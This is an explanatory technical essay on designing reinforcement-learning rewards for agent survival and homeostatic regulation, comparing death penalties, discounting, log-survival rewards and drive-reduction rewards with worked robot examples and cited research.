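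No finite penalty can reproduce this ranking in every environment. If a sample earns a reward of 1 and death earns minus one million, the robot will accept an extra risk of death of just under one in a million to collect one more sample. A larger penalty only lowers the risk it will accept. An infinite penalty also fails, because a plan with a 1% risk of death and a plan with a 99% risk would both have an expected return of minus infinity, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

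A pair of numbers can represent the robot's goal. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, correspond to utilities that are lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. Later entries matter only if the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough when there is a single infinitely bad outcome. For the robot, the first entry is minus the probability of death and the second measures the samples. In their formula, each step's reward is weighted by the probability of surviving everything that follows, so samples from a run that ends in death do not count.

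This departure from scalar reward is milder than a cap on risk because it keeps the independence axiom. A finite problem with suitable discounting still has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. With a cap on risk, the best policy may have to be random and may change with the starting state.

Under strict priority for survival, however, if the charger is even slightly safer than the field, the robot never leaves it, no matter how many samples are waiting. An animal that risks a fight over a mate does not give survival strict priority, and neither does an engineer who sends a robot into a field when it could stay indoors. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon.

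They also point out that a scalar reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it does not change. Suppose a trip to the field yields at most ten samples and raises the risk of death by at least one in a thousand. Any penalty for death above 10,000 then keeps the robot on the charger, just as strict priority would. But a penalty just above 10,000 is too small to keep it there if the field is safer and the trip adds a risk of only one in a million.

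### Remaining what one was at the start

Self-production raises a different difficulty, because the goal is to maintain the organisation the agent already has. In a simplified version, the robot can run either of two programs, and its goal is to keep the one it started with. Let A be a later step on which it runs program 1, and B a later step on which it runs program 2. A is better if the robot started with program 1, and B is better if it started with program 2.

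The first step therefore reverses the ranking of what follows, which violates temporal γ-indifference. The axiom requires γ · (u(A) − u(B)) to be positive after a start with program 1 and negative, perhaps with a different γ, after a start with program 2. Since γ is never negative, u(A) would have to be both greater and less than u(B). The other four axioms hold, because the designer can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the program stays the same and 0 to the rest.

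The task "always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason. So does a task that Abel and colleagues use as a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which Bowling and colleagues call *entailment*. It has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. For a self-maintenance example, suppose a robot travels back and forth between two charging posts. Its battery overheats if it plugs in at both and runs flat if it plugs in at neither, so it must plug in at exactly one, and either will do. Suppose also that the reward can depend only on which post the robot is at and whether it plugs in.

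The robot visits the posts on the same schedule whatever it does, so its return is the sum of a part earned at the first post and a part earned at the second. It follows that

V(first only) + V(second only) = V(both) + V(neither)

where V is the return of each policy. If the two good policies share the highest return, the two bad policies must have that return as well. It makes no difference if the designer allows the good policies to have unequal returns, because they cannot both beat both of the bad ones when the two sums are equal.

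In each case the designer can repair the failure by adding the missing fact to the state. For the robot at the charging posts, that fact is a reading of its battery. For the robot with two programs, the state can include a pair, the starting program and the current one, with a reward of 1 whenever they match. The pair (1, 1) is better than (1, 2), and (2, 2) is better than (2, 1), whatever came before. The theorem allows this because Bowling and colleagues let a designer's states include more than is needed to predict the environment, such as a small machine that keeps track of past events.

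Adding a record of an earlier program makes the state larger, with n² pairs for n possible programs, and the record must stay accurate. The designer must also choose which program to record. Suppose the robot switches program at step 10 and never switches back. It loses one reward if the designer compares each step's program with the previous step's, but every reward from then on if the designer compares it with the starting program. The choice matters even more if the designer tolerates small changes, because a robot compared only with its previous program can change gradually, without losing any reward, until nothing of the original is left.

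In a small environment that the designer knows completely, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues can check whether a goal can be written as a reward. It starts from a list of acceptable policies. For each of these, and for each policy that differs from one of them by a single action, it calculates how often the agent is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. It then searches for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and the others a lower one, and reports failure if none exists. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

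Abel and colleagues applied the algorithm to random lists of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the lists had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the policies on a list became less alike. Self-maintenance is an easier case than a random list. The policies that never let the robot die can differ in many ways, but they all keep it alive, and the survival reward above gives them all a return of 0 and every other policy less.

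### Several numbers with a minimum for each

A designer can give the reward several components instead of enlarging the state. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies rewards of this kind, where a policy is acceptable if its expected return in each component reaches that component's minimum.

Miura's solution to the entailment example uses two rewards. One action earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, −1), with a discount factor of 0.9, and the discounted totals must be at least 2 and −8. An agent that always takes the first action gets (0, 0) and falls short of the first minimum. An agent that always takes the second gets (10, −10) and falls short of the second minimum. Only policies that take a different action in each state meet both. For the robot at the charging posts, this means its discounted total of charging must lie between 2 and 8, much as regulation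 requires a variable to stay within a band. Abel and Ho mention more recent work on similar goals, in which the agent must keep an accumulated total within a given range.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted frequencies of taking each action in each state. A scalar reward with a minimum makes one straight cut through the space of points and accepts every policy on one side. In the entailment example, the acceptable policies are at opposite corners of a parallelogram and the unacceptable ones are at the other two. No single cut separates them, but two parallel cuts do, so the reward must have two components. Miura proves that for any finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, a vector reward with a minimum for each component can accept all the acceptable policies and reject all the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable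 policy has the same discounted frequencies as an unacceptable one. The number of components need not exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

Hamidi and Deacon cite this result in support of keeping an organism's objectives separate. It shows that vectors express more than scalars, but it depends on the minimums, which bring back the difficulty with the independence axiom. Miura notes that sets of acceptable policies can violate that axiom. One number is enough for the charging posts once the state includes the battery reading. But a designer who insists on a 10% cap on the risk of death needs a separate component for death, with a minimum of −0.1, and has to accept the reversals that come with it.

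### Ways of living that have no ranking

Hamidi and Deacon's other argument concerns completeness. Evolution, they argue, requires only that an organism persist well enough to replicate, and this has produced a great variety of organisms that nobody can rank. Grass, for example, is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. They conclude that the goal of self-persistence has no complete ordering and so can't be written as a scalar reward.

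The first part of this argument is mistaken because a coarse ranking can still be complete. A pass-or-fail criterion sorts histories into two levels, which is enough to compare every pair. Any two histories in which the organism replicates are equally good, any two in which it fails are equally bad, and every success is better than every failure. Abel and Ho likewise describe a set of acceptable policies as a preference with two classes.

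If the criterion applies to probabilities, it violates independence instead. Suppose a plan passes when it gives at least a 90% chance of survival. A plan with a 90% chance is then better than one with an 80% chance. Mixing each evenly with certain survival raises the chances to 95% and 90%. Both mixtures pass, so they tie, although independence requires the first to remain better. "Good enough" can therefore be a problem for the reward hypothesis, but it violates a different axiom from the one that Hamidi and Deacon name.

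The variety of species does not support Hamidi and Deacon's argument either. Completeness applies to a single preference, held by an agent or its designer, over the possible histories of one agent, so it does not require anyone to rank the life of grass against that of a grasshopper. To show that completeness fails, they would need one agent with two possible ways of living, where neither is better for it and the two are not equally good.

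*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives some reason to think that such cases exist. Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same currency, and infer that a reward can encode only goals without incomparable values, which cannot be ranked, or incommensurable values, which have no common unit. The point about units needs qualifying, because a robot that puts survival strictly before samples can rank every pair of plans even though it has no exchange rate between the two. Completeness excludes incomparable values, but the axioms require a common unit only when they include continuity.

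When neither of two options seems better, one way to detect incomparability is to improve one of them slightly. If they were equal, the improved one should now be better, so if it isn't, they were incomparable. Under the survival reading, options are never incomparable, because two probabilities of survival are either equal or one is higher. Options could be incomparable under regulation, where someone may have no view on whether being five degrees too hot is worse than being ten units short of charge. A designer can settle that by choosing a formula for the drive, and could defend the choice by its effect on survival.

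It is much less clear how to settle this for self-production. Suppose a flood is about to destroy the robot. It can send its program and memories to a new body, or it can save its body but lose its memories. Someone might think neither option is a better way for the robot to keep itself going, and still think so if the first option would also save one of the old sensors. If that is their considered view, the goal is incomplete and no reward matches it exactly.

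A reward can still respect the comparisons that such a goal includes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues allow a task to be a partial ordering of policies, and a reward realises the task if the returns agree with every comparison in the ordering, whatever they imply about the pairs it leaves out. A designer could therefore rank both escapes above destruction, but would also have to give each escape a number. Even equal numbers would not keep the escapes unranked, because if rescuing a sensor earned any reward, the robot would choose whichever escape also rescued one.

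## Writing a reward for staying alive

The survival reward from the previous section, −1 at death and 0 at every other step, has at least three alternatives: giving 1 for every step alive, discounting the death penalty, or using the logarithm of the probability of surviving each step. In all four, death is an absorbing state, which the robot never leaves. In the battery robot's world, where nothing happens by chance, all four rewards give the survival ranking from the first section.

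The rewards lead to different choices once survival is uncertain. The *hazard* is the probability that a robot alive now dies in the next step. Suppose the robot can gather in a field beside a road, where its hazard is 0.01 at every step, or in a quiet field, where its hazard is 0.001.

### A penalty for dying

As before, the expected return under the death penalty without a discount is minus the probability that the robot dies by the horizon. A robot with a constant hazard h survives n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, the expected return is therefore about −0.63 beside the road and −0.10 in the quiet field.

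This difference shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Under any constant hazard above zero the robot eventually dies, so the returns for both fields approach −1. Bowling and colleagues avoid this tie by comparing policies at each finite length, where the quiet field always has the higher return. But an algorithm that estimates the infinite sum would find the same value for both fields. The infinite sum can distinguish policies if some of them give the robot a chance of never dying. For example, if the hazard is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the robot lives for ever with probability 1/2 and its expected return is −0.5.

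A death penalty with a deadline ignores when the robot dies. If the deadline is step 100, dying at step 1 costs the same as dying at step 99. That is reasonable in a hospital, where the main question may be whether a patient goes home. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) takes as its ideal objective the probability that a patient survives a stay in intensive care. The hazard h(s, a) depends on the patient's state s and the treatment a. The paper's "survival Q function" is the probability that the patient survives the stay if doctors give treatment a now and follow a given policy afterwards. It follows that

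Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) · (average Q at the next step)

where the average is over the states that a surviving patient may reach. Survival probabilities multiply from step to step, whereas rewards add, but this is still a return of the kind that the Markov Reward Theorem allows. The reward is 1 for leaving intensive care alive and 0 before that, and the discount at each step is the probability of surviving it.

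### A reward for every step alive

If the robot earns 1 for each step that it begins alive, its undiscounted expected return is its expected lifetime. With a constant hazard h, this is 1/h, or 100 steps beside the road and 1,000 in the quiet field. This reward therefore distinguishes the two fields even with no deadline.

Maximising expected lifetime is a different goal from maximising the chance of being alive at a deadline. Suppose one plan keeps the robot alive until it dies at step 99. Another kills it at step 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise keeps it alive until step 120. The expected lifetimes are 99 steps and 12.9, so the first plan is much better under the reward for living. But if a rescue team arrives at step 100, only the second plan gives the robot any chance of being alive to meet it. The second plan is also better under the death penalty, with an expected reward of −0.9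 against −1 for the first.

Expected lifetime also becomes infinite as soon as a policy offers any chance of living for ever, whether that chance is 10% or 90%. A discount keeps the sum finite, but it changes the comparison between the two fields:

| Discount factor | Beside the road | Quiet field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 |

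With a discount factor of 0.9, a life ten times as long is worth only 8% more. The longer life still ranks higher, but a small extra reward for samples beside the road would now outweigh 900 additional steps of life.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the discount in a way that makes these numbers easier to understand. If the robot's mission ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, for reasons unrelated to the robot, then (1 − γ) times the discounted time alive is the probability that the robot is still alive when the mission's last step begins. At a discount factor of 0.9, the mission lasts ten steps on average, and the probabilities are 0.917 and 0.991. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore suits a robot needed for about ten steps, and is a poor choice for one that should last for years.

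### What a discount does to a distant death

Discounting the penalty for death has the same effect. Suppose the robot receives the penalty of −1 on the first step that it begins dead, so that a death at step N adds −γᴺ to the return. One plan is safe until step 50, when the robot is certain to die. The other carries a 1% risk of death at step 1 and no danger afterwards. At γ = 0.9, the first plan has an expected return of −0.9⁵⁰, or about −0.005, and the second has −0.01 × 0.9, or −0.009. A robot that maximises expected return therefore chooses the first plan, even though it is certain to die at step 50.

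Similarly, a battery robot with a full charge would rather run flat at step 100 than take a one-in-ten-thousand risk of running flat at step 1. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 reverses the first comparison, since certain death at step 50 then lowers the return by about 0.61. But the same problem appears at later steps, because the agent still prefers certain death at step 460 to the 1% risk at step 1.

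With the same discount, the death penalty and the reward for living are in fact a single goal. A robot that dies at step N has collected

1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

for living, and has paid γᴺ for dying. The first amount rises exactly as the second falls, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies alike. Without a discount they come apart, as the rescue team shows. A designer who is going to discount anyway may spend less time choosing between them and more time choosing γ.

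### Rewarding the logarithm of the survival probability

Yoshida objects that earlier work on survival used hand-made rewards with no guarantee that they lead to survival, and tries to derive a reward instead. The agent's goal is to survive all of the next T steps. Let p(s) be the probability of surviving the next step in state s. Yoshida proposes the natural logarithm, log p(s), as the reward. A perfectly safe step earns 0, and every other step earns less.

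The derivation starts with a trajectory, a sequence of states, observations and actions. Given the trajectory, the probability of surviving it is the product of the probabilities of surviving its steps. A policy's survival probability S is the average of this product over the trajectories that the policy can produce:

S = E[p(s₀) · p(s₁) · … · p(s_T₋₁)]

A logarithm turns a product into a sum, which is the form that a return needs. But the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

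log S ≥ E[log p(s₀) + log p(s₁) + … + log p(s_T₋₁)]

The right-hand side is the expected undiscounted return under Yoshida's reward. It is a lower bound on log S, so increasing it also increases the lower bound on the survival probability.

The gap between the two sides has an exact form. Write P(τ) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, and P(τ | alive) for the probability of the same trajectory given that the robot survives. By Bayes's theorem, P(τ | alive) = P(τ) · P(alive | τ)/S. Putting this into the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, gives

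Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/P(τ | alive)] = log S − E[log P(alive | τ)]

The gap is therefore the divergence between what happens to all robots and what happens to the survivors. It is zero when chance doesn't affect how much danger a robot faces, which is true in both fields because the hazard in each is constant. A hundred steps beside the road give a total reward of 100 × log 0.99, or −1.005. Raising e to that power gives 0.37, which is exactly the probability of surviving those steps.

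When luck does matter, the gap can change the ranking. Suppose the robot can get past a mountain by going over it or through a tunnel. Calm weather and storms are equally likely. If it goes over, it survives with probability 1.0 in calm weather and 0.2 in a storm. In the tunnel, it survives with probability 0.5 in any weather. Going over gives a 60% chance of survival overall, so a robot maximising its chance of survival should choose it. But the expected log reward is ½ log 1 + ½ log 0.2 = −0.80 for going over and log 0.5 = −0.69 for the tunnel. The gap is 0.29 for going over and 0 for the tunnel, which is enough to give the more dangerous route the higher expected reward.

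The result also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state doesn't include the weather, the robot has a 0.6 chance of surviving the mountain. The reward is then log 0.6, or −0.51, and the mountain ranks first, even though the danger is the same as when the weather is included. This is awkward for a reward that Yoshida presents as the first "fundamental" one for survival.

A designer who knows p(s) can avoid the gap by giving a reward of minus the hazard, p(s) − 1, at each step that the robot begins alive. The expected sum of these rewards is exactly minus the probability of death, because each step's expected reward is minus the probability that the robot dies at that step. This sum is −0.4 for the mountain and −0.5 for the tunnel, whether or not the state includes the weather.

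When there is no deadline, the log reward has one advantage over the plain death penalty, because the two fields never score the same. Yoshida's objective is the average reward per step, including the limit as the horizon grows, and this average stays at −0.010 beside the road and −0.001 in the quiet field.

But it fails if some states are certain to be fatal. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the reward then has the same defect as an infinite penalty for death. Yoshida avoids this by making the boundary of the viable set gradual, so that the robot has some chance of surviving in every state.

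### A grid world with food and poison

Yoshida tested the log reward in a simulated three-by-three grid. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or eats. Its battery holds up to 100 units and loses one per step. The grid contains two objects, A and B, at random positions. Eating A adds five units to the battery. Eating B, the poison, halves the probability of surviving that step. An object moves whenever the agent eats it, and B also has a 1% chance of moving at each step. The agent's inputs are its own position, the positions of both objects, the kind of object it has eaten and which of twenty bands its battery level falls in. It starts with no information about which object is food.

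At battery level E, and without poison, the probability of surviving a step is

p = exp(−(E − 60)²/1000)

which gives 1 at a level of 60, about 0.90 at 50, 0.41 at 30 and 0.03 at 0. The reward is therefore −(E − 60)²/1000, with a further −0.69 for poison. Food never earns a positive reward. It helps only by bringing the battery closer to 60, and eating at a high charge makes matters worse.

The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, using a table of estimated returns for each observation and action. Each episode began at a battery level of 60 and ended when the agent died. After every 1,000 episodes, Yoshida froze the table and ran 1,000 test episodes. An agent that acted at random did not survive beyond 25 steps. As training went on, the learning agent's median lifetime grew well past that, it ate more food, and its battery level at death settled around 60. The median number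 of poisonous objects it ate was zero throughout.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to survive from the log reward. It is weaker evidence for the derivation, because the derivation has no discount and the experiment used a discount factor of 0.95. Yoshida compared the agent only with random behaviour, so we can't tell whether a simple death penalty would have worked as well. Yoshida also concedes that another reward might produce faster learning.

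The result also depends heavily on the survival formula. In the first section's version of the battery robot, a charge of 100 is perfectly safe. Here an agent at 100 survives each step with a probability of only 0.20, so "always recharge" would kill it within a few steps. Yoshida's formula softens the edge of the viable set, which gives the agent a set point of 60 and makes survival in this grid very close to regulation.

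### Why the zero point matters

All these rewards assign 0 to the steps after death (or after the single penalty), and so does a typical task reward with no term for death. Where zero lies relative to the rewards the agent gets while alive therefore determines whether staying alive maximises its reward.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study death in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, and some of these hypotheses assign probabilities to the next observation that add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, because the interaction stops if no observation arrives. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if the missing probability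 led to an absorbing state with a reward of 0, although the model specifies neither that state nor its reward.

They then consider an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, it never takes an action that leads to certain death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

Suppose the battery robot receives 0.5 for each step alive and 0 after death, with a discount factor of 0.9. Living for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5, and dying at once is worth 0, so the robot stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward the robot receives while alive, living for ever is worth −5 and dying at once is still worth 0, so the robot destroys itself. This happens only because the subtraction leaves out the steps after death. If the designer also subtracts 1 from each of those steps,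 dying at once is worth −10 and the robot again prefers to stay alive.

Suppose the return is multiplied by 1 − γ. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant κ to the reward for each step alive then adds exactly κ times the probability of surviving until the random end of the mission to the expected return. A positive κ therefore adds a survival goal with weight κ, and a negative κ adds a goal of dying.

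Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the agent's behaviour before any reward becomes negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2. The risky action has an even chance of ending the interaction, in which case the agent doesn't receive the 2. The reward at step t has the weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 and 1.4. Always choosing the safe action is now worth 0.4 and always choosing the risky one about 0.47, so the agent takes an even chance of death at every step, although both rewards are still positive.

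Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability in AIXI's beliefs has much to do with death. A hypothesis may simply stop making predictions, and they argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. On that reading, an agent with negative rewards that assumes the worst about what it cannot predict expects the lowest possible reward once the predictions stop, so it has no reason to seek that outcome. This objection is about how to interpret AIXI's beliefs, so it doesn't affect the battery robot, whose designer has defined death explicitly.

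### Why the theorem forbids a shift

Under the Markov Reward Theorem, a designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number but cannot add a constant. Adding five to the utility of every history leaves a goal unchanged, as noted earlier, but adding five to every reward can change it because longer histories gain more. With a reward of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, one step of life has a utility of 0.5 and two steps have 0.95. Subtracting 1 from each reward changes these utilities to −0.5 and −0.95, so the shorter life now has the higher utility.

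Bowling and colleagues set the utility of the empty history to 0, so a constant can no longer be added to all utilities. A positive reward then means that taking the step is better than taking no step at all. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves this meaning, but subtracting 1 from every reward may not. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if their histories have equal length, the discount is constant, and the steps after the agent dies are included, because every policy's return then changes by the same amount.

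### The zero point in practice

Engineers meet this problem whenever an episode can end early. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to move by learning from human motion, includes a constant positive reward at each step to discourage the robot from ending the episode and to keep its total reward positive. Milosevic and colleagues train a simulated body with 90 muscles to walk with a reward of 1 − f, where f is a measure of effort. The 1 acts as a reward for surviving, because exceeding a limit on speed, force or torque reduces the credit for that step and all later ones, much as a risk of death would. Without this reduction, the 1 would make no difference if every episode had the same length.

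The bias can also appear unintentionally. In adversarial imitation learning, one network estimates how closely an agent's behaviour resembles an expert's, and the agent receives a reward based on that estimate. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that some common formulas for this reward are always positive and others always negative. The agent tends to prolong the episode when rewards are positive, even if the task is to reach a goal and stop, and to end it when they are negative, even if the task is to survive. Both tendencies arise because the terminal state has an implicit reward of 0.

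*DERAIL* (2020) provides a pair of tests for this bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is 1 in the first test and −1 in the second. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well on the first test and badly on the second, so a good score on either test alone may reflect only a bias.

One remedy, from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), is to give the absorbing state its own reward, learned from the expert's behaviour, and to count it at every step after the episode ends. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of −1 per step in that state adds −9 to the return at the final step. A formula can give this sum directly, but in the paper's experiments, using it made learning much less stable than treating the absorbing state as an ordinary state.

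Human preference data may not settle the zero point either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies an algorithm that fits a function to human preferences and then uses that function as a reward. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change how well it fits the data, so the constant is arbitrary. But when episodes vary in length, the constant can determine whether the agent should end them.

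Yoshida's log reward is vulnerable as well, because it is never positive. The derivation adds up the rewards for all T steps, including any after the robot's death, but an episode that stops at death normally leaves those later steps out. Suppose the robot must soon make a crossing that it has a 10% chance of surviving, and can first eat a poison that halves its chance of surviving the current step. Over all the steps, the return is −2.30 without the poison and −3.00 with it. If the sum stops at death, a robot that eats the poison has a 50% chance of dying before it receives the crossing's reward of −2.30, so its expected return is −0.69 − 1.15, or −1.84. Eating the poison therefore gives the robot a higher expected return, although it cuts its chance of survival from 10% to 5%.

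Martin and colleagues see a possible use for the zero point. They suggest that an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, which might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. But they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### Learning about death from a single life

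A robot that learns from its own experience faces another difficulty, because it receives the penalty for death only when it can no longer learn. Yoshida's agent died many times in training and could learn from those deaths because it kept its table of estimates between episodes, but a robot in a field may have only one life.

Martin and colleagues prove a version of this for AIXI. For any dangerous environment, there is a safe one that makes the same predictions, conditional on the agent's survival. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives the safe environment more weight, and only its death could count as evidence against that environment. AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying therefore falls towards zero, however dangerous the true environment is.

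Suppose the robot beside the road initially thinks the road is equally likely to be harmless or to have a hazard of 0.01 per step. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 27%, and after 500 steps less than 1%, though the traffic hasn't changed. But if it believes that jumping off a cliff is fatal and never jumps, surviving elsewhere gives it no evidence against that belief.

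This favours a reward based on the hazard, such as Yoshida's log reward or the exact version, because the robot can receive it while still alive. But computing that reward requires a value for the hazard. Yoshida assumes that the survival probability is already available to the robot's body or its learning agent, and suggests that evolution might provide it. An engineer could estimate it from cases where earlier robots were destroyed.

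### Choosing a reward by what "survive" means

Suppose the robot beside the road can make one attempt to cross to the quiet field, and the crossing kills it with probability 0.95. If it arrives, its hazard drops from 0.01 to 0.001 for good. Whether it should try depends on what survival means:

| Meaning of "survive" | Reward | Discount | Stay | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be alive at step 100 | −1 at death | None before the deadline | 37% chance | 4.5% chance |
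| Live as long as possible on average | 1 per step alive | None | 100 steps | 51 steps |
| Be alive when a mission of uncertain length ends | 1 per step alive, or −1 at death | γ is the chance that the mission continues (here 0.9) | 92% chance | 14% chance |
| Be alive in the very distant future | Log survival probability, averaged over steps | None | −0.010 per step | −0.001 per step |

The robot should stay under the first three meanings and cross under the fourth. An average over an endless run gives no weight to a one-time risk, however large, so only the later hazard counts. Crossing is a good choice for someone who needs the robot at step 1,000, when its chance of being alive is 1.8% if it crosses and about one in 23,000 if it stays. It is a bad choice for anyone who needs the robot sooner, because the robot would probably last for dozens of steps if it stayed.

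## Writing a reward for keeping internal variables in range

The survival rewards are the same in all safe states. A battery robot that faces no danger earns as much at a charge of 5 as at 60. Regulation requires the charge to stay near its set point, so the reward has to depend on the distance between them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) made the best-known proposal in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They reward an agent for bringing its internal variables closer to their set points, and prove that maximising this reward amounts to keeping the variables close to those points over time. The proof requires the agent to discount the future, and it doesn't cover agents that can die.

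### Rewarding a fall in the drive

Let h₁ to h_N be the essential variables and h₁* to h_N* their set points. The drive is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the designer chooses the exponents n and m. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose the robot's set point is a charge of 60 and its drive is the distance from 60. Recharging at 50 brings it to 59, which cuts the drive from 10 to 1 and earns a reward of 9. Recharging again brings it to 68, which raises the drive from 1 to 8 and earns −7. The reward for recharging therefore depends on the robot's current charge.

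Keramati and Gutkin recommend n > m > 1, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. For example, if n is twice m and there is only one variable, the drive is the square of the deviation. Gaining nine units of charge then gives a reward of 99 at a charge of 50 and 459 at a charge of 30.

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed drive reduction in the 1940s, but his version couldn't explain why animals act before they have any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Unlike a thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature, a simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward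 learned the same response, because warming up early reduced the total deviation over the following day.

### What the discounted return measures

The discounted return under this reward is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for instance, is subtracted once in full and added back once with weight γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

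G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

If γ is below 1, the weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the return is the initial drive, D₀, minus a weighted average of the later ones. No policy can change D₀, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the smallest average deviation, with earlier deviations counting for more.

Suppose the robot starts at 50 and a charger can bring it to 60 and hold it there. With γ = 0.9, recovering in the first step gives a return of 10. If the robot stays at 50 for two steps and recovers in the third, it receives the same reward two steps later, so its return is 8.1.

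With γ = 1, the two recoveries earn the same total reward. The intermediate drives cancel, so the total after T steps is D₀ − D_T. The robot could run down to a charge of 1 on its way from 50 to 60 and still collect a total of 10. Averaging the reward over an endless run doesn't distinguish between policies either, because the average is zero for every policy. "Gather down to 20, then recharge to 100" gets the same average as "recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather", although the first deviates eight times as much.

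Keramati and Gutkin explain this with an hour's walk over hills from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, where height represents drive. A walker who gives more weight to the near future goes down quickly and stays at the bottom as long as possible. If all times count equally, the summed ascents and descents, which are what the reward measures, depend only on the two end points. Keramati and Gutkin say this of the summed height, but that still depends on the route, since an hour mostly in the valley has a lower total than an hour on the ridge.

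The slip matters because they conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, and they use this to explain why animals discount. But the need for a discount comes from their choice of reward. An agent whose reward at each step is the negative of its drive, −D(t+1), can regulate itself over a fixed period without a discount. With a discount, this reward and theirs rank every pair of policies the same way.

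### A reward that ranks nothing

Someone might think it more consistent to discount the later drive inside the reward as well, and write

r(t) = D(t) − γD(t+1)

The first step then subtracts γD₁, and the second step, which is weighted by γ, adds it back. If the drive stays within some limit, everything cancels except D₀, so every policy has the same return. In the example, recovering in the first step earns 10 and nothing afterwards. Staying at 50 for two steps earns 1 and then 0.9 after discounting, and recovering in the third step earns 8.1, for the same total of 10. This reward therefore expresses no goal, even though at γ = 0.99 it differs from the drive-reduction reward by only 1% of the later drive.

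Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the framework, mention a link with reward shaping. This is a technique for speeding up learning with extra rewards that do not change which policy is best, and D(t) − γD(t+1) has exactly the form that such extra rewards take. The drive-reduction reward splits into this part and a second one:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

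The part in brackets may help the agent learn by giving it immediate feedback, but the ranking depends only on the small penalty at the end.

### Mixing regulation with other rewards

The factor 1 − γ causes a problem when the robot has other work to do. Suppose it starts at its set point and can earn a reward of 1 per step for samples by letting its charge sit 20 units too low for ever. The deviation reduces its return by 20 at any discount factor, because the robot is penalised only once, when the drive rises. The samples add 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The robot therefore keeps to its set point at γ = 0.9 but abandons it at γ = 0.99. A designer who wants a fixed trade-off between samples and deviation should use the penalty −D(t+1), because its total grows with the horizon just as the reward for samples does.

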